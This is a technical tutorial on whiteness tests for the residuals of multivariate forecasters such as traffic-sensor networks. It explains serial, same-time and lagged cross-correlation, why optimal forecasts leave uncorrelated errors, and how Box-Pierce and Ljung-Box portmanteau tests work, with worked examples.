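# Testing whether forecast residuals are white: leftover correlation in time and space in multivariate forecasters

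## What are forecast residuals, and what does it mean for them to be white?

A multivariate forecaster is a model that predicts many time series at once, such as the traffic speed at every sensor in a city or the electricity use of several hundred businesses. A residual, or forecast error, is the difference between a true value and its forecast. Statisticians have searched residuals for leftover patterns since at least 1950, when Durbin and Watson published a test for correlation between successive errors. If the errors follow a pattern, part of the next error is predictable, and a forecast that allowed for it would have been better. Errors without such a pattern are called white noise, a term that comes from white light and refers to noise with equal intensity at every frequency. With many series, errors can follow several kinds of pattern, and authors differ on which kinds must be absent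 for the errors to count as white.

### The table of residuals

A tutorial on neural networks that forecast linked series, Cini, Marisca and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting*, uses the example of sensors that measure the speed of vehicles at crossroads. Suppose there are N sensors and T time steps. At each step the model takes in past speeds, along with things like the hour and the weather, and forecasts the next reading at every sensor. Write $y_{i,t}$ for the speed at sensor i at step t, and $\hat{y}_{i,t}$ for the forecast of it made one step earlier. The residual is

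$$e_{i,t} = y_{i,t} - \hat{y}_{i,t}.$$

If the model forecasts 50 km/h and the sensor records 46, the residual is −4. Over the whole period the residuals fill a table with N rows and T columns, apart from gaps where a sensor failed. Some authors instead take the forecast minus the observation, as Zambon and Alippi (2022) do in *AZ-whiteness test*, which introduced a whiteness test for series linked by a graph. This flips the sign of every residual, so the product of any two residuals stays the same, and so does every correlation.

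What residuals measure depends on which data they come from. The lecture slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* define residuals through "fitted values" and point out that these are often not true forecasts, because the model's parameters are estimated from the full data set, including the values the model then "predicts". Residuals on data the model was not fitted to are errors in the ordinary sense.

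A residual also differs from an innovation, which is the part of a new observation that nobody could have predicted from the past. Let $m_{i,t}$ be the best possible forecast, meaning the average of $y_{i,t}$ given everything that had happened before, and let $u_{i,t} = y_{i,t} - m_{i,t}$ be the innovation. Then

$$e_{i,t} = u_{i,t} + (m_{i,t} - \hat{y}_{i,t}).$$

The bracketed term is the part of the residual due to the model's shortcomings. Changing the model changes this term but not the innovation. The table shows only the sum of the two, which is why a test is useful.

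### Where each kind of correlation sits

Suppose two sensors, A and B, each take a reading every five minutes on the same road, with B downstream of A. Their residuals can be correlated in several ways. A jam at A may last longer than the model expects, making A's residual negative at both 08:00 and 08:05. This is serial correlation, which is between residuals of one series at different times. A sudden shower may slow traffic at both sensors within the same five minutes, producing same-time correlation. Slow traffic may also pass A at 08:00 and reach B at 08:05, producing lagged cross-correlation, in which A's residual is correlated with B's residual one step later.

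The autocovariance matrix keeps all of these apart. The lag h is the number of time steps between the two residuals under comparison, and the entry of $\Gamma(h)$ in row i and column j is the covariance between series i now and series j h steps ago:

$$\Gamma(h)_{ij} = \operatorname{cov}(e_{i,t},\, e_{j,t-h}).$$

The definition presumes that these covariances depend on the gap h and not on the date t. Dividing each entry by the standard deviations of its two series turns covariances into correlations. For the two sensors,

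$$\Gamma(0)=\begin{pmatrix}\operatorname{var}(e_{A,t}) & \operatorname{cov}(e_{A,t},e_{B,t})\\ \operatorname{cov}(e_{B,t},e_{A,t}) & \operatorname{var}(e_{B,t})\end{pmatrix},\qquad
\Gamma(1)=\begin{pmatrix}\operatorname{cov}(e_{A,t},e_{A,t-1}) & \operatorname{cov}(e_{A,t},e_{B,t-1})\\ \operatorname{cov}(e_{B,t},e_{A,t-1}) & \operatorname{cov}(e_{B,t},e_{B,t-1})\end{pmatrix}.$$

The off-diagonal entries of $\Gamma(0)$ show same-time correlation between series. The diagonal entries of $\Gamma(1)$ show serial correlation, and its off-diagonal entries show lagged cross-correlation. $\Gamma(0)$ is symmetric, but $\Gamma(1)$ generally is not, because A's past may correlate with B's present even if B's past does not correlate with A's present. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Time Series* describes this as A leading B. Negative lags add no information, because $\Gamma(-h)$ is the transpose of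 $\Gamma(h)$.

Some numbers make the difference concrete. Let A's residuals be independent draws with mean zero and variance 4, unrelated to anything in the past. Let half of each one turn up at B five minutes later, on top of fresh and independent noise with variance 3:

$$e_{B,t} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,e_{A,t-1} + w_t .$$

B's variance is then ¼ × 4 + 3 = 4, and the matrices are

$$\Gamma(0)=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Gamma(1)=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

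A's residual has a correlation of 2/4 = 0.5 with B's residual at the next time step, and a forecaster that used this correlation would cut B's error variance from 4 to 3. An analyst who checked only for serial correlation within each sensor and for correlation between the two sensors at the same time step would find none.

*Multivariate Time Series* gives an example that is nearly the reverse: two noise series with variances 4 and 1, a same-time covariance of 1, and no covariance at any other lag. The correlation is again 0.5, but it is now in $\Gamma(0)$, and $\Gamma(1)$ is the zero matrix. Both residuals become known at the same time, so a forecast made beforehand can use neither.

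### Uncorrelated, unpredictable, independent

So far "no pattern" has meant zero covariance, which is the weakest of three conditions that all go by the name of white noise. Covariance registers only straight-line relationships. A series can have zero autocovariance at every lag and still be partly predictable. Take independent shocks $\varepsilon_t$ with mean zero and form

$$x_t = \varepsilon_t + b\,\varepsilon_{t-1}\varepsilon_{t-2}.$$

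Every autocovariance of $x_t$ at nonzero lags is zero, because each product in it contains some shock an odd number of times and averages to zero. But anyone who knew the last two shocks could forecast $x_t$ more accurately with $b\,\varepsilon_{t-1}\varepsilon_{t-2}$ than with zero.

The middle condition excludes this case. Chang, Jiang and Shao (2022), in *Testing the Martingale Difference Hypothesis in High Dimension*, call a set of series a martingale difference sequence if its expected value, given the whole past of all the series, is always zero:

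$$\mathbb{E}(e_t \mid e_{t-1}, e_{t-2}, \dots) = 0 .$$

Under this condition, no function of past residuals, linear or nonlinear, improves on a forecast of zero for the next one. The past must include all the series. The same authors note that each share in a market can satisfy the condition on its own while yesterday's return on one share predicts today's return on another. Sensors A and B are an example of this.

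Independence is stronger still, since it also requires that the spread of the next residual not depend on the past. Traffic errors could easily violate this, with large errors of unpredictable sign during the rush hour and small ones at night. *Diagnostic checking of periodic vector autoregressive time series models with dependent errors* (2024) simulates noise of this type by multiplying three successive draws from a normal distribution, $\eta_t\eta_{t-1}\eta_{t-2}$. The newest draw has mean zero whatever came before, so the product is a martingale difference and is uncorrelated. But successive products share two of their three factors. If the draws have variance 1, the squares of successive products have a correlation of 8/26, or about 0.31, so a large error makes another large error more likely, though its sign is still unpredictable.

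For residuals with mean zero and finite variance, independence implies the martingale difference condition, which in turn implies zero autocovariance at every non-zero lag. Neither converse holds in general. Many texts call independent residuals strong white noise, usually requiring identical distributions as well, and call uncorrelated residuals weak white noise. For point forecasts, the martingale difference condition arguably matters most, since it concerns the expected value of the next error. Most tests examine correlation instead because it is far easier to estimate.

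### White over time, and white over time and space

There is a second ambiguity, about which pairs of residuals the condition covers. The econometrics lecture notes *Analysis of Multiple Time Series* give the usual definition for vectors: mean zero, no covariance with the past, and some finite covariance matrix within each time step. They leave that last matrix free, so the components may be correlated with one another at the same moment. Residuals that meet this definition are serially white:

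$$\Gamma(h)=0 \ \text{ for every } h\ge 1,\qquad \Gamma(0)\ \text{unrestricted}.$$

Work on sensor networks often uses a stricter meaning. Cini and colleagues describe white noise as a process with no correlation between different points in time and space. Residuals are white in this sense if $\Gamma(h)$ is zero for every h of 1 or more and $\Gamma(0)$ is diagonal. With two sensors, the stricter definition requires one more covariance to be zero. With the 485 electricity meters in one of the tutorial's data sets, it requires 117,370 more. The textbook noise with a same-time correlation of 0.5 is serially white but not white in time and space. Whether such residuals are a fault in the forecaster depends on what information was available to it at the time of the forecast.

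### What a test takes as its starting point

A whiteness test starts from a null hypothesis, such as "these residuals are serially white". The analyst computes a test statistic from the data, a single number whose distribution under the null hypothesis is at least approximately known. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. It is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The analyst rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, commonly 5%.

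A test's size is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when it is true, which should match the chosen level. Its power is how often it rejects the null hypothesis when it is false, which depends on how far the truth is from the null hypothesis and on how much data there is. For example, if one series has a true lag-1 correlation of 0.1, a simple 5% test of that correlation detects it about 17% of the time with 100 time steps and about 88% with 1,000. When a test fails to reject, the residuals may therefore be white, or the record may be too short to detect the correlation.

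Published tests use different null hypotheses for whiteness, often under the same name. In *Testing for high-dimensional white noise* (2022), the null hypothesis is zero autocovariance at every non-zero lag. *Rank Based Tests for High Dimensional White Noise* (2022) defines white noise as independent and identically distributed. Zambon and Alippi (2022) used full independence across both time and space. Their 2023 paper, *Assessment of Spatio-Temporal Predictors in the Presence of Missing and Heterogeneous Data*, states the null hypothesis of the same test as no correlation between any two residuals, though the theorem behind the test's threshold still requires independence.

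That last mismatch is common, and it can make a test reject true white noise more or less often than its nominal level. *Diagnostic checking in FARIMA models with uncorrelated but non-independent error terms* (2019) warns that the standard tests that pool many lags, such as the well-known Ljung-Box test, assume independent noise and may be invalid when the noise is uncorrelated but dependent. Dependence between series can also distort the rejection rate. In *An Adaptive $L_2$-type Test for High-dimensional White Noise*, Chang, He and colleagues (2026) simulated 200 series over 200 steps, 5,000 times, with vectors that were independent from one step to the next. When the series were also independent of each other, the test from *On testing for high-dimensional white noise* (2018) rejected 5.18% of the time at a nominal 5%. When the series were uncorrelated but tended to have large values at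 the same moments, the same test rejected 22.62% of the time. The noise was white in both cases, so the excess over 5% came from an assumption about the noise that is not part of the null hypothesis.

### Why accuracy measures do not settle the matter

The usual way to judge a forecaster is to average the size of its residuals. The mean absolute error averages $|e_{i,t}|$, and the mean squared error averages $e_{i,t}^2$. Both are good for ranking one model against another. Neither shows how far the best model is from the best possible one, because part of every residual is innovation. For squared error the split is exact:

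$$\mathbb{E}[e_{i,t}^2] = \mathbb{E}[u_{i,t}^2] + \mathbb{E}[(m_{i,t}-\hat{y}_{i,t})^2].$$

The cross term is zero because the innovation averages zero given the past, and both forecasts depend only on the past. From the errors alone, we can estimate only the left-hand side, the total mean squared error. Sensors A and B both have a mean squared error of 4. At A, all of it is innovation, so no model could do better. At B, innovation accounts for 3, and a better model could remove the remaining 1.

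Cini and colleagues show the same thing with trained networks. They used artificial data and set the noise level themselves, so they could calculate the lowest achievable mean absolute error, 0.3192. Of the four recurrent networks that did not use the links between series, the best scored 0.3991. That is 25% above the optimum, although the network looks close to its limit when compared only with the other three, which scored 0.3999, 0.4047 and 0.4388. Networks that did use the links scored between 0.3193 and 0.3197. For real traffic, the optimum is unknown, so there is no such reference value for the lowest error in the tutorial's comparison on Los Angeles highway data, 3.06. These networks are of a kind several years old, but newer ones face the same difficulty, and Zambon and Alippi still call accuracy measures "inherently comparative" in the version of their paper published in 2026.

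The residuals of the network that scored 0.3991 did show that part of its error was avoidable. Its AZ-whiteness statistic averaged 51.7 on pairs of neighbouring series at the same step, and the test rejects whiteness at the 5% level for anything beyond about ±2. Computing the statistic didn't require the known optimum, but it also didn't show how much of the error was avoidable, which was a fifth of the total.

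## Why should a good forecaster leave white residuals, and when should it not?

Correlated residuals count against a forecaster only if the best possible forecaster would not leave them. For one-step forecasts judged by squared error, a proof shows that the best forecaster leaves no correlation over time, either within a series or between series. The proof does not cover correlation between series at the same time step. It also needs changes for forecasts several steps ahead, for models with a limited input and for models trained on something other than squared error.

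### Why the best forecast leaves no correlation over time

A model that forecasts $m_{i,t}$, the average of $y_{i,t}$ given the whole past, leaves only the innovation $u_{i,t}$ as its residual. No model can reduce the innovation's contribution to the mean squared error, so this conditional mean is the best forecast under squared error.

Write $\mathcal{F}_{t-1}$ for everything available just before step t, including the past readings of all the series. Let Z be any number computed from it, such as the last reading at sensor B, the square of that reading, or the hour of the day. Then

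$$\mathbb{E}[u_{i,t}\,Z] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Z\;\mathbb{E}[u_{i,t}\mid\mathcal{F}_{t-1}]\,\big] = \mathbb{E}[Z\cdot 0] = 0 .$$

The first equality averages in two stages, first over the possible outcomes at step t given one particular past, and then over all possible pasts. In the first stage the past is fixed, so Z is a constant and can move outside the inner average. This leaves the average innovation given the past inside, which is zero by definition.

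One allowed choice of $Z$ is $u_{j,t-h}$, the best forecaster's residual for series j some h ≥ 1 steps earlier, because it is a reading minus a forecast and both existed before step t. The covariance between $u_{i,t}$ and $u_{j,t-h}$ is therefore zero for every pair of series, so $\Gamma(h)=0$ for every h ≥ 1. The same result follows by contradiction. If a past residual had a nonzero correlation ρ with $u_{i,t}$, adding the right multiple of it to the forecast would cut the error variance by a fraction ρ², so the original forecast would not have been the best.

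Patton and Timmermann (2005), in *Testable Implications of Forecast Optimality*, prove the result for a single series under weak assumptions. Means and variances must be finite, but the series need not be linear, normally distributed or constant in variance, so the result applies to neural networks as much as to textbook models. They do not account for the error from estimating a model's parameters, which every trained model has. They also require the available information to include at least the whole past of the series. With many series, it must include the whole past of all of them.

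### Why same-time correlation can remain

The argument fails at h = 0. Z would have to be $u_{j,t}$, the other series' residual at the same step, which we cannot compute from the past and so cannot move outside the inner average. The proof therefore places no restriction on $\Gamma(0)$, and neither does the definition of serially white.

Take two sensors on the same road that a sudden shower can slow together:

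$$y_{A,t} = m_{A,t} + s_t + a_t, \qquad y_{B,t} = m_{B,t} + s_t + b_t .$$

The shared shock $s_t$ has variance 3.2, and the local shocks $a_t$ and $b_t$ each have variance 0.8. All three are independent of one another and of the past. Each sensor's innovation then has variance 4, and the two innovations have covariance 3.2, so their correlation is 0.8. All three shocks have mean zero given the past, so $m_{A,t}$ and $m_{B,t}$ are still the best forecasts. No forecast of either sensor based on the two sensors' past readings can have a mean squared error below 4.

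Adding 0.8 times B's residual at step t to the forecast for A at the same step would cut the error variance from 4 to 1.44. But the two readings arrive together, so this is useful only for filling a gap in A's record or when B reports first.

The correlation matters for statements about both sensors at once. If the shocks are normally distributed, both sensors fall below their forecasts about 40% of the time, compared with 25% if the shocks were independent. The sum of the two forecasts is still the best forecast of the sum, but its error variance is 4 + 4 + 2 × 3.2 = 14.4 instead of 8. A 95% interval for the sum that assumed independence would contain the actual sum only about 86% of the time. The effect grows with the number of series. For the total consumption of 485 electricity meters with equal error variances and a same-time correlation of 0.1 between every pair, the standard deviation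 of the error is seven times what it would be if the errors were independent.

Same-time dependence among residuals implies room for improvement only if the innovations of different series are uncorrelated. Zambon and Alippi left out this condition in 2022 when they wrote, in presenting a graph-based whiteness test, that any dependence among residuals, including spatial dependence, means that better training or a better model family could improve the forecaster. Their artificial data met the condition because they drew the noise separately for every sensor, and the optimal predictor passed their test on neighbouring pairs with a p-value of 0.82. If they had added a shock shared across sensors, the same predictor would have left correlated residuals and, with enough data, failed. In the 2026 version of their follow-up paper, they still treat correlation as a sign of structure that the model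 has missed, but add that the analysis does not by itself identify the cause.

Same-time correlation can also be avoidable. Write $d_{i,t} = m_{i,t} - \hat{y}_{i,t}$ for the model's shortfall at series i. Since $d_{i,t}$ depends only on the past, it is uncorrelated with every innovation at step t, and

$$\mathbb{E}[e_{i,t}\,e_{j,t}] = \mathbb{E}[u_{i,t}\,u_{j,t}] + \mathbb{E}[d_{i,t}\,d_{j,t}] .$$

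The first term represents the effect of the shower, which nobody could foresee. The second appears when a model makes related mistakes at both sensors, for instance by ignoring an upstream jam that will reach them both. In the previous section, the network with a statistic of 51.7 had residual correlation from the second term, because its data had independent noise. With real traffic, we observe only the sum of the two terms, so a rejection on neighbouring pairs alone does not show which term caused it.

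### Forecasts more than one step ahead

The proof assumed that the last residual was available at the time of the forecast. For longer horizons it isn't. Suppose a series follows $y_t = 0.8\,y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, with independent shocks of variance 1. The best forecast two steps ahead is $0.64\,y_t$. Its error and the error of the next such forecast are

$$e_{t+2|t} = \varepsilon_{t+2} + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+1}, \qquad e_{t+3|t+1} = \varepsilon_{t+3} + 0.8\,\varepsilon_{t+2}.$$

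The two-step errors for steps t+2 and t+3 both contain $\varepsilon_{t+2}$. Their covariance is 0.8 and each has variance 1.64, so the lag-1 correlation is 0.8/1.64, or about 0.49. No forecaster could use this correlation, because the forecast for step t+3 is made at step t+1, before the reading for step t+2 has come in. The most recent two-step error available by then is the one for step t+1, which is made up of $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ and $\varepsilon_t$. It has no shock in common with the error for step t+3, so the lag-2 correlation is zero.

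In general, the errors of the best h-step forecast can be correlated up to lag h − 1 but not beyond, as Patton and Timmermann prove under squared error. In a linear model, these errors are a moving average of order h − 1, which is the latest shock plus a weighted sum of the h − 1 shocks before it. *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting* (2024) extends this form to nonlinear autoregressions, with an added remainder that depends on how curved the relationship is. The same lag limit applies to cross-correlation between series. Correlation within the limit can be large. For the series above, optimal forecasts 12 steps ahead, or one hour with five-minute readings, leave a lag-1 correlation of 0.80.

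Errors for different horizons are also correlated when the forecasts start from the same moment. In the example, the one-step error $\varepsilon_{t+1}$ has a correlation of 0.62 with the two-step error. This affects networks that output a whole window of future values at once. In Zambon and Alippi's framework, each residual can be a vector covering the window, and consecutive vectors will usually be correlated however good the forecasts are. Their 2022 experiments avoided the problem by forecasting one step ahead. With longer horizons, an analyst can test the one-step residuals separately, or test only lags of h and above.

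### Models with a limited input

Most neural forecasters use a fixed window of recent readings. Cini and colleagues define the task as approximating the distribution of the next value given the full past, using only the last W steps. The best forecast from a window is the average next value given that window, and its error is uncorrelated with anything computed from the window alone. The error can still be correlated with past residuals, because even the latest residual depends on a forecast that used a reading now outside the window.

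Suppose a sensor's deviation from its usual speed partly repeats after a day, which is 288 five-minute steps:

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-288} + \varepsilon_t ,$$

with independent shocks of variance 3. Zambon and Alippi used a window of 12 steps in all their 2022 forecasting experiments. Here the last 12 readings carry no information about the next one, so the best forecast from them is always zero. The residual is then $y_t$ itself, with variance 4 and a correlation of 0.5 at lag 288. In this case the correlation is usable, since a model with a day-long window would reach a variance of 3. No amount of further training with the short window would do so. Zambon and Alippi accordingly name the width of the window as one thing to change when temporal correlation is the larger problem.

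At best, a model that forecasts each sensor from its own past leaves no serial correlation within any sensor's residuals, but lagged cross-correlation between the residuals of different sensors may remain.

Forecasting each reading with its average given all past readings leaves errors that are uncorrelated over time, even when sensors observe a hidden state with noise, because the proof does not depend on how the readings arise. *TEFL* (2026), a method that uses past residuals to correct new forecasts, argues that in this setting even an oracle built on the true data-generating mechanism leaves errors that are correlated from one step to the next. That can be true of a cruder predictor, but not of this average. For example, suppose the hidden state follows $x_t = 0.8\,x_{t-1} + w_t$ and the sensor records $y_t = x_t + v_t$, where both kinds of noise are independent with variance 1. Multiplying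 the last reading by the true coefficient, 0.8, leaves the error $w_t + v_t - 0.8\,v_{t-1}$, which has a lag-1 correlation of −0.30. A Kalman filter, which combines all past readings with the right weights, leaves uncorrelated errors.

### Models trained on other kinds of error

Many forecasters minimise absolute error instead of squared error. The best forecast is then the median of the next value given the past, because at the median a small shift up or down helps as often as it hurts. Whatever the past, the residual is as likely to be positive as negative, so past values can't be used to predict its sign, though they may still help predict its size and its average.

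Suppose traffic on a road moves at 60 km/h when the road is free and 20 km/h when it is jammed. The probability of a jam is 0.4 if the road was jammed one step earlier and 0.1 otherwise. A jam is always less likely than free flow, so the median forecast is always 60. Its residual is 0 on a free road and −40 in a jam, and because jams are more likely after jams, the residuals have a lag-1 correlation of 0.3. The conditional mean is 44 after a jam and 56 otherwise, and its residuals are serially uncorrelated. It has a lower mean squared error than the median forecast (178 against 229) but a higher mean absolute error (8.9 against 5.7). A whiteness test that rejects the median forecast correctly shows that the forecast isn't the conditional mean, but a user who cares about absolute error has no reason to change it.

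The rule about signs is hard to see in this example because some residuals are exactly zero. If normal noise with a standard deviation of 1 km/h is added to both speeds, the median shifts slightly below 60 so that half the readings fall on each side of it, whatever the past. The signs of the median's residuals are then unpredictable, but the residuals still have a correlation of 0.28. Without the noise, the conditional mean's residual is positive exactly when the road is free, so its signs have a correlation of 0.3 even though the residuals are uncorrelated. Tests based on signs, such as the AZ-whiteness test, can therefore give different results from tests based on ordinary correlation for the same optimal forecast.

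Patton and Timmermann give the general rule. No small change to the best forecast can reduce the expected loss given the past, so the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecast averages zero given the past. They call this derivative the generalized forecast error. For one-step forecasts, it is the quantity that should be white, and it is proportional to the residual only for squared error.

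| Loss for a residual e | Best forecast | What the past cannot predict |
|---|---|---|
| e² | mean | the average of e |
| \|e\| | median | the sign of e |
| exp(e) − e − 1 | log of the average of exp(y) | the average of exp(e) |

The last row is linex, an asymmetric loss that penalises forecasts that are too low far more than forecasts that are too high. A grid operator who must buy extra power at short notice might have costs of this shape. The best forecast is then biased upward, by a margin that depends on how uncertain the next value is. *Optimal Prediction Under Asymmetric Loss* shows that this margin generally varies over time, so volatility affects even a point forecast.

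Asymmetric loss can leave serial correlation in the residuals of an optimal forecast, as in a process that Patton and Timmermann pair with linex loss. The series has mean zero in both a calm state, where its standard deviation is 0.5, and a turbulent state, where it is 2. The calm state persists from one step to the next with probability 0.95, and the turbulent state with probability 0.90. Under squared error, the best forecast is always zero and the residuals are serially white. Under linex loss, if the forecaster can tell which state the last step was in, the best forecast is 0.37 above the mean after a calm step and 1.91 above it after a turbulent one. High margins above the mean tend to follow high margins, which gives the residuals a lag-1 correlation of 0.22. *Properties of Optimal Forecasts* shows that every standard property of an optimal forecast can fail when the loss is asymmetric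 and the data nonlinear.

These failures require a changing margin. If only the mean of the series depends on the past, while the spread and shape of the noise stay fixed, the margin is constant and doesn't affect correlation. The best one-step forecast then leaves serially white residuals under any loss that depends only on the residual. Patton and Timmermann applied this to 84 quarterly inflation forecasts from 1983 to 2003, each the median of a survey of professional forecasters. The errors averaged −0.35, significantly different from zero, so the forecasts were not optimal under squared error. But the spread of the errors looked constant, and a Ljung-Box test found no significant serial correlation up to lag 12. The forecasts may well have been optimal for people who minded underestimating inflation more than overestimating it.

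### White residuals from a poor forecaster

Even under squared error, the proof shows only that the best one-step forecast leaves serially white residuals, and many worse forecasts do too. In Zambon and Alippi's 2022 experiments, a recurrent network that used the links between sensors had a mean absolute error of 0.327 on artificial data, 2.5% above the optimum of 0.319. The test did not detect this gap, with p-values of 0.53 on temporal pairs, 0.59 on spatial pairs and 0.96 on both together. Later networks came much closer to the optimum on similar data, as the previous section described.

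The gap can be far larger. Start from 0.3 and apply the rule

$$y_t = 2\,y_{t-1}^2 - 1$$

again and again. The series runs 0.3, −0.82, 0.34, −0.76, 0.16 and so on, and for almost every starting value it settles into a pattern with mean zero, variance ½ and no correlation at any lag. A model that always forecasts zero leaves serially white residuals with variance ½, while the rule itself predicts every value exactly. Correlation does not register the relationship because the next value is a parabola in the last one: 0.3 and −0.3 lead to the same place, so the best straight line is flat. Less extreme cases occur among models in common use. *Testing for white noise under unknown dependence and its applications to goodness-of-fit* (2009) names bilinear and nonlinear moving-average models as sources of series that are uncorrelated but predictable.

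The best linear forecast from the past leaves residuals that are uncorrelated with every linear function of the past. The residuals are therefore serially white, even if the data are nonlinear.

White residuals can even come from a bad linear forecaster on data with no pattern at all. Let the readings be independent normal draws with mean zero and variance 1, so that the best forecast is zero. Suppose a model instead forecasts

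$$\hat{y}_t = 1.5\,y_{t-1} + 0.75\,y_{t-2} + 0.375\,y_{t-3} + \dots,$$

with each weight half the one before. Its residuals have variance 4, four times the optimum, and yet their correlations cancel exactly at every lag. Because they are normally distributed, they are even independent of one another. No analysis of the residuals alone would reveal the fault, but comparing them with the model's inputs would, since each residual has a correlation of −0.75 with the previous reading. Patton and Timmermann's tests allow for this by regressing the errors on any variables that were available when the forecaster made the forecast.

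A poor forecaster of several series can also pass if each series is tested separately. Those tests would miss a link like the one from sensor A to sensor B in the previous section, which appears only off the diagonal of $\Gamma(1)$.

Sometimes the autocovariance matrices also fail to reveal a predictable pattern. Let A and B be independent fair coin tosses at each step, scored +1 or −1, and let $C_t = A_{t-1}B_{t-1}$. Given only A's last toss or only B's, C is still equally likely to be +1 or −1. Every autocovariance matrix is zero at non-zero lags, and $\Gamma(0)$ is diagonal. A model that forecasts zero for all three series therefore leaves residuals that are white in time and space, even though multiplying the last tosses of A and B would predict C perfectly. Any two of these residuals are independent, so a test that examines residuals two at a time cannot find the pattern, however much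 data it has.

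## How do portmanteau tests check for correlation over time?

The best one-step forecast under squared error leaves residuals with no correlation at any non-zero lag. To check a forecaster, an analyst can estimate these correlations and test whether they are further from zero than chance would explain. But an analyst who tested 20 lags separately, each at the 5% level, would find at least one significant correlation in about 64% of white series. A portmanteau test avoids this build-up of false positives by pooling the correlations at many lags into one statistic with one threshold.

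### From one lag to many

The test that Durbin and Watson published in 1950 and 1951 examines only lag 1. It compares successive residuals of a regression through

$$DW = \frac{\sum_{t=2}^{n}(e_t-e_{t-1})^2}{\sum_{t=1}^{n}e_t^2} \approx 2(1-r_1),$$

where n is the number of time steps and $r_1$ is the correlation between each residual and the one before it. The statistic lies between 0 and 4, and a value of 2 means no correlation. Its distribution depends on the inputs of the regression, so Durbin and Watson gave two critical values instead of one, and a result between them is inconclusive. The test is also invalid when the inputs include past values of the series itself, which rules it out for most forecasters.

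Box and Pierce (1970) extended the check to many lags. They were working with autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) models, which forecast a series from a weighted sum of its last p values and its last q errors. The autocorrelation of the residuals at lag h is

$$r_h = \frac{\sum_{t=h+1}^{n} e_t\,e_{t-h}}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} e_t^2}.$$

If the residuals are independent noise and the record is long, $r_h$ is roughly normal with mean zero and variance 1/n, and its values at different lags are nearly independent. Each $n r_h^2$ then averages about 1. Adding up m lags gives the Box-Pierce statistic,

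$$Q_{BP} = n\sum_{h=1}^{m} r_h^2 .$$

For white residuals, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, the distribution of a sum of m squared independent standard normal variables. The analyst rejects whiteness when Q is above the 95th percentile of that distribution. Because the correlations in Q are squared, a positive correlation at one lag can't cancel a negative one at another.

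The variance 1/n is slightly too large, because the top of the fraction adds up only n − h products while the bottom adds up n squares. A closer value is (n − h)/(n(n + 2)). Ljung and Box (1978) divided each squared autocorrelation by this instead:

$$Q_{LB} = n(n+2)\sum_{h=1}^{m}\frac{r_h^2}{n-h}.$$

The correction matters mainly for short records. With n = 50 time steps and m = 20 lags, the Box-Pierce statistic averages about 15.2 for white noise instead of 20, so the test rejects too rarely. *Diagnostic Checking for Wasserstein Autoregression* (2025) gives these two statistics and a third, which adds m(m + 1)/(2n) to the Box-Pierce statistic. In this example, that adds 4.2 and raises the average to about 19.4.

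### A worked example

Suppose the residuals of one sensor over 200 time steps have autocorrelations of 0.15, 0.10 and −0.05 at lags 1, 2 and 3. Then

$$Q_{LB} = 200\times 202\times\left(\frac{0.0225}{199}+\frac{0.0100}{198}+\frac{0.0025}{197}\right)\approx 7.12 .$$

The 5% threshold with 3 degrees of freedom is 7.81, so the residuals pass the test of all three lags. Lag 1 contributes 4.57, which is above the threshold of 3.84 for 1 degree of freedom, so the residuals fail a test of that lag alone. If the residuals come from a model with one parameter fitted to the same 200 readings, the three-lag test has only 2 degrees of freedom and its threshold drops to 5.99, so the residuals fail that test too.

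| Lags tested | Ljung-Box statistic | p-value, no fitted parameters | p-value, one fitted parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.57 | 0.033 | undefined |
| 1 to 2 | 6.61 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| 1 to 3 | 7.12 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| 1 to 10 | 14.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

The last row assumes that each of the seven extra lags adds 1, its average for white noise.

The p-values differ between the last two columns because fitting a model removes some correlation from its own residuals. Take the autoregression $y_t = \varphi y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$. Least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the previous reading. If φ is small, the previous reading is mostly the previous residual, so the fit also forces $r_1$ close to zero. In long records, the standard deviation of $r_1$ is |φ|/√n instead of 1/√n. With φ = 0.3 and 200 steps, that is 0.021 instead of 0.071. An $r_1$ of 0.10 is therefore nearly five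 standard deviations from zero, even though the matching Durbin-Watson value of 1.8 is close to 2, the value for no correlation.

Box and Pierce allowed for this by subtracting the number of fitted coefficients, p + q, from the degrees of freedom. With one coefficient and one lag, this leaves zero degrees of freedom, so that entry in the table is undefined. The subtraction applies to residuals on the data used for fitting, not to errors on new data.

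### How many lags to test

The table also shows how the number of lags affects the result. Adding lags that carry no correlation raises the threshold faster than the statistic, so the test misses a real correlation at lag 1. Testing too few lags misses any correlation at longer lags. Grigoletto and Lisi (2026), in *Portmanteau Goodness-of-Fit Tests in the Presence of Simple, Mixed, and Multiple Seasonal...*, collect several rules of thumb: 5 lags, 20 lags, the natural logarithm of n, or the smaller of 10 and n/5. For 200 time steps, the last two give about 5 lags and 10 lags. None of these rules has proved best in general.

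Whatever rule an analyst uses to choose the number of lags, the choice has to come before the test result. An analyst who tested lag 1, then lags 1 to 3, and reported whichever test rejected would reject white noise about 8% of the time instead of 5%. Escanciano and Lobato (2009) proposed a fixed rule that picks the number of lags from the data and penalizes each extra lag.

A less drastic option is to give distant lags less weight. Fisher and Gallagher (2012) multiplied the term for lag h by (m − h + 1)/m, so with three lags the weights are 1, 2/3 and 1/3. In the worked example, with no fitted parameters, the weighted statistic is 6.10 and its p-value is about 0.035, compared with 0.068 for the unweighted test. The weighting helps here because most of the correlation is at lag 1, but it would hurt if the correlation were at lag 3. Monti (1994) kept the Ljung-Box weights but replaced each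 autocorrelation with a partial autocorrelation, the correlation at lag h that remains after accounting for all shorter lags. Her test has more power than the Ljung-Box test when the model includes too few past errors.

### Seasonal lags

The lags in a test need not be consecutive. In hourly traffic data, the same hour yesterday is 24 steps back and the same hour last week is 168 steps back. A test of lags 1 to 10 does not examine either, and a test of every lag up to 168 dilutes both. Suppose that 1,344 hourly residuals, or eight weeks of them, have a true correlation of 0.1 at lag 24 and none at other lags. The approximate power of a 5% Ljung-Box test is then

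| Lags tested | Power |
|---|---|
| 24 only | 96% |
| 24, 48, 72, 96, 120 | 83% |
| 1 to 24 | 50% |
| 1 to 168 | 18% |

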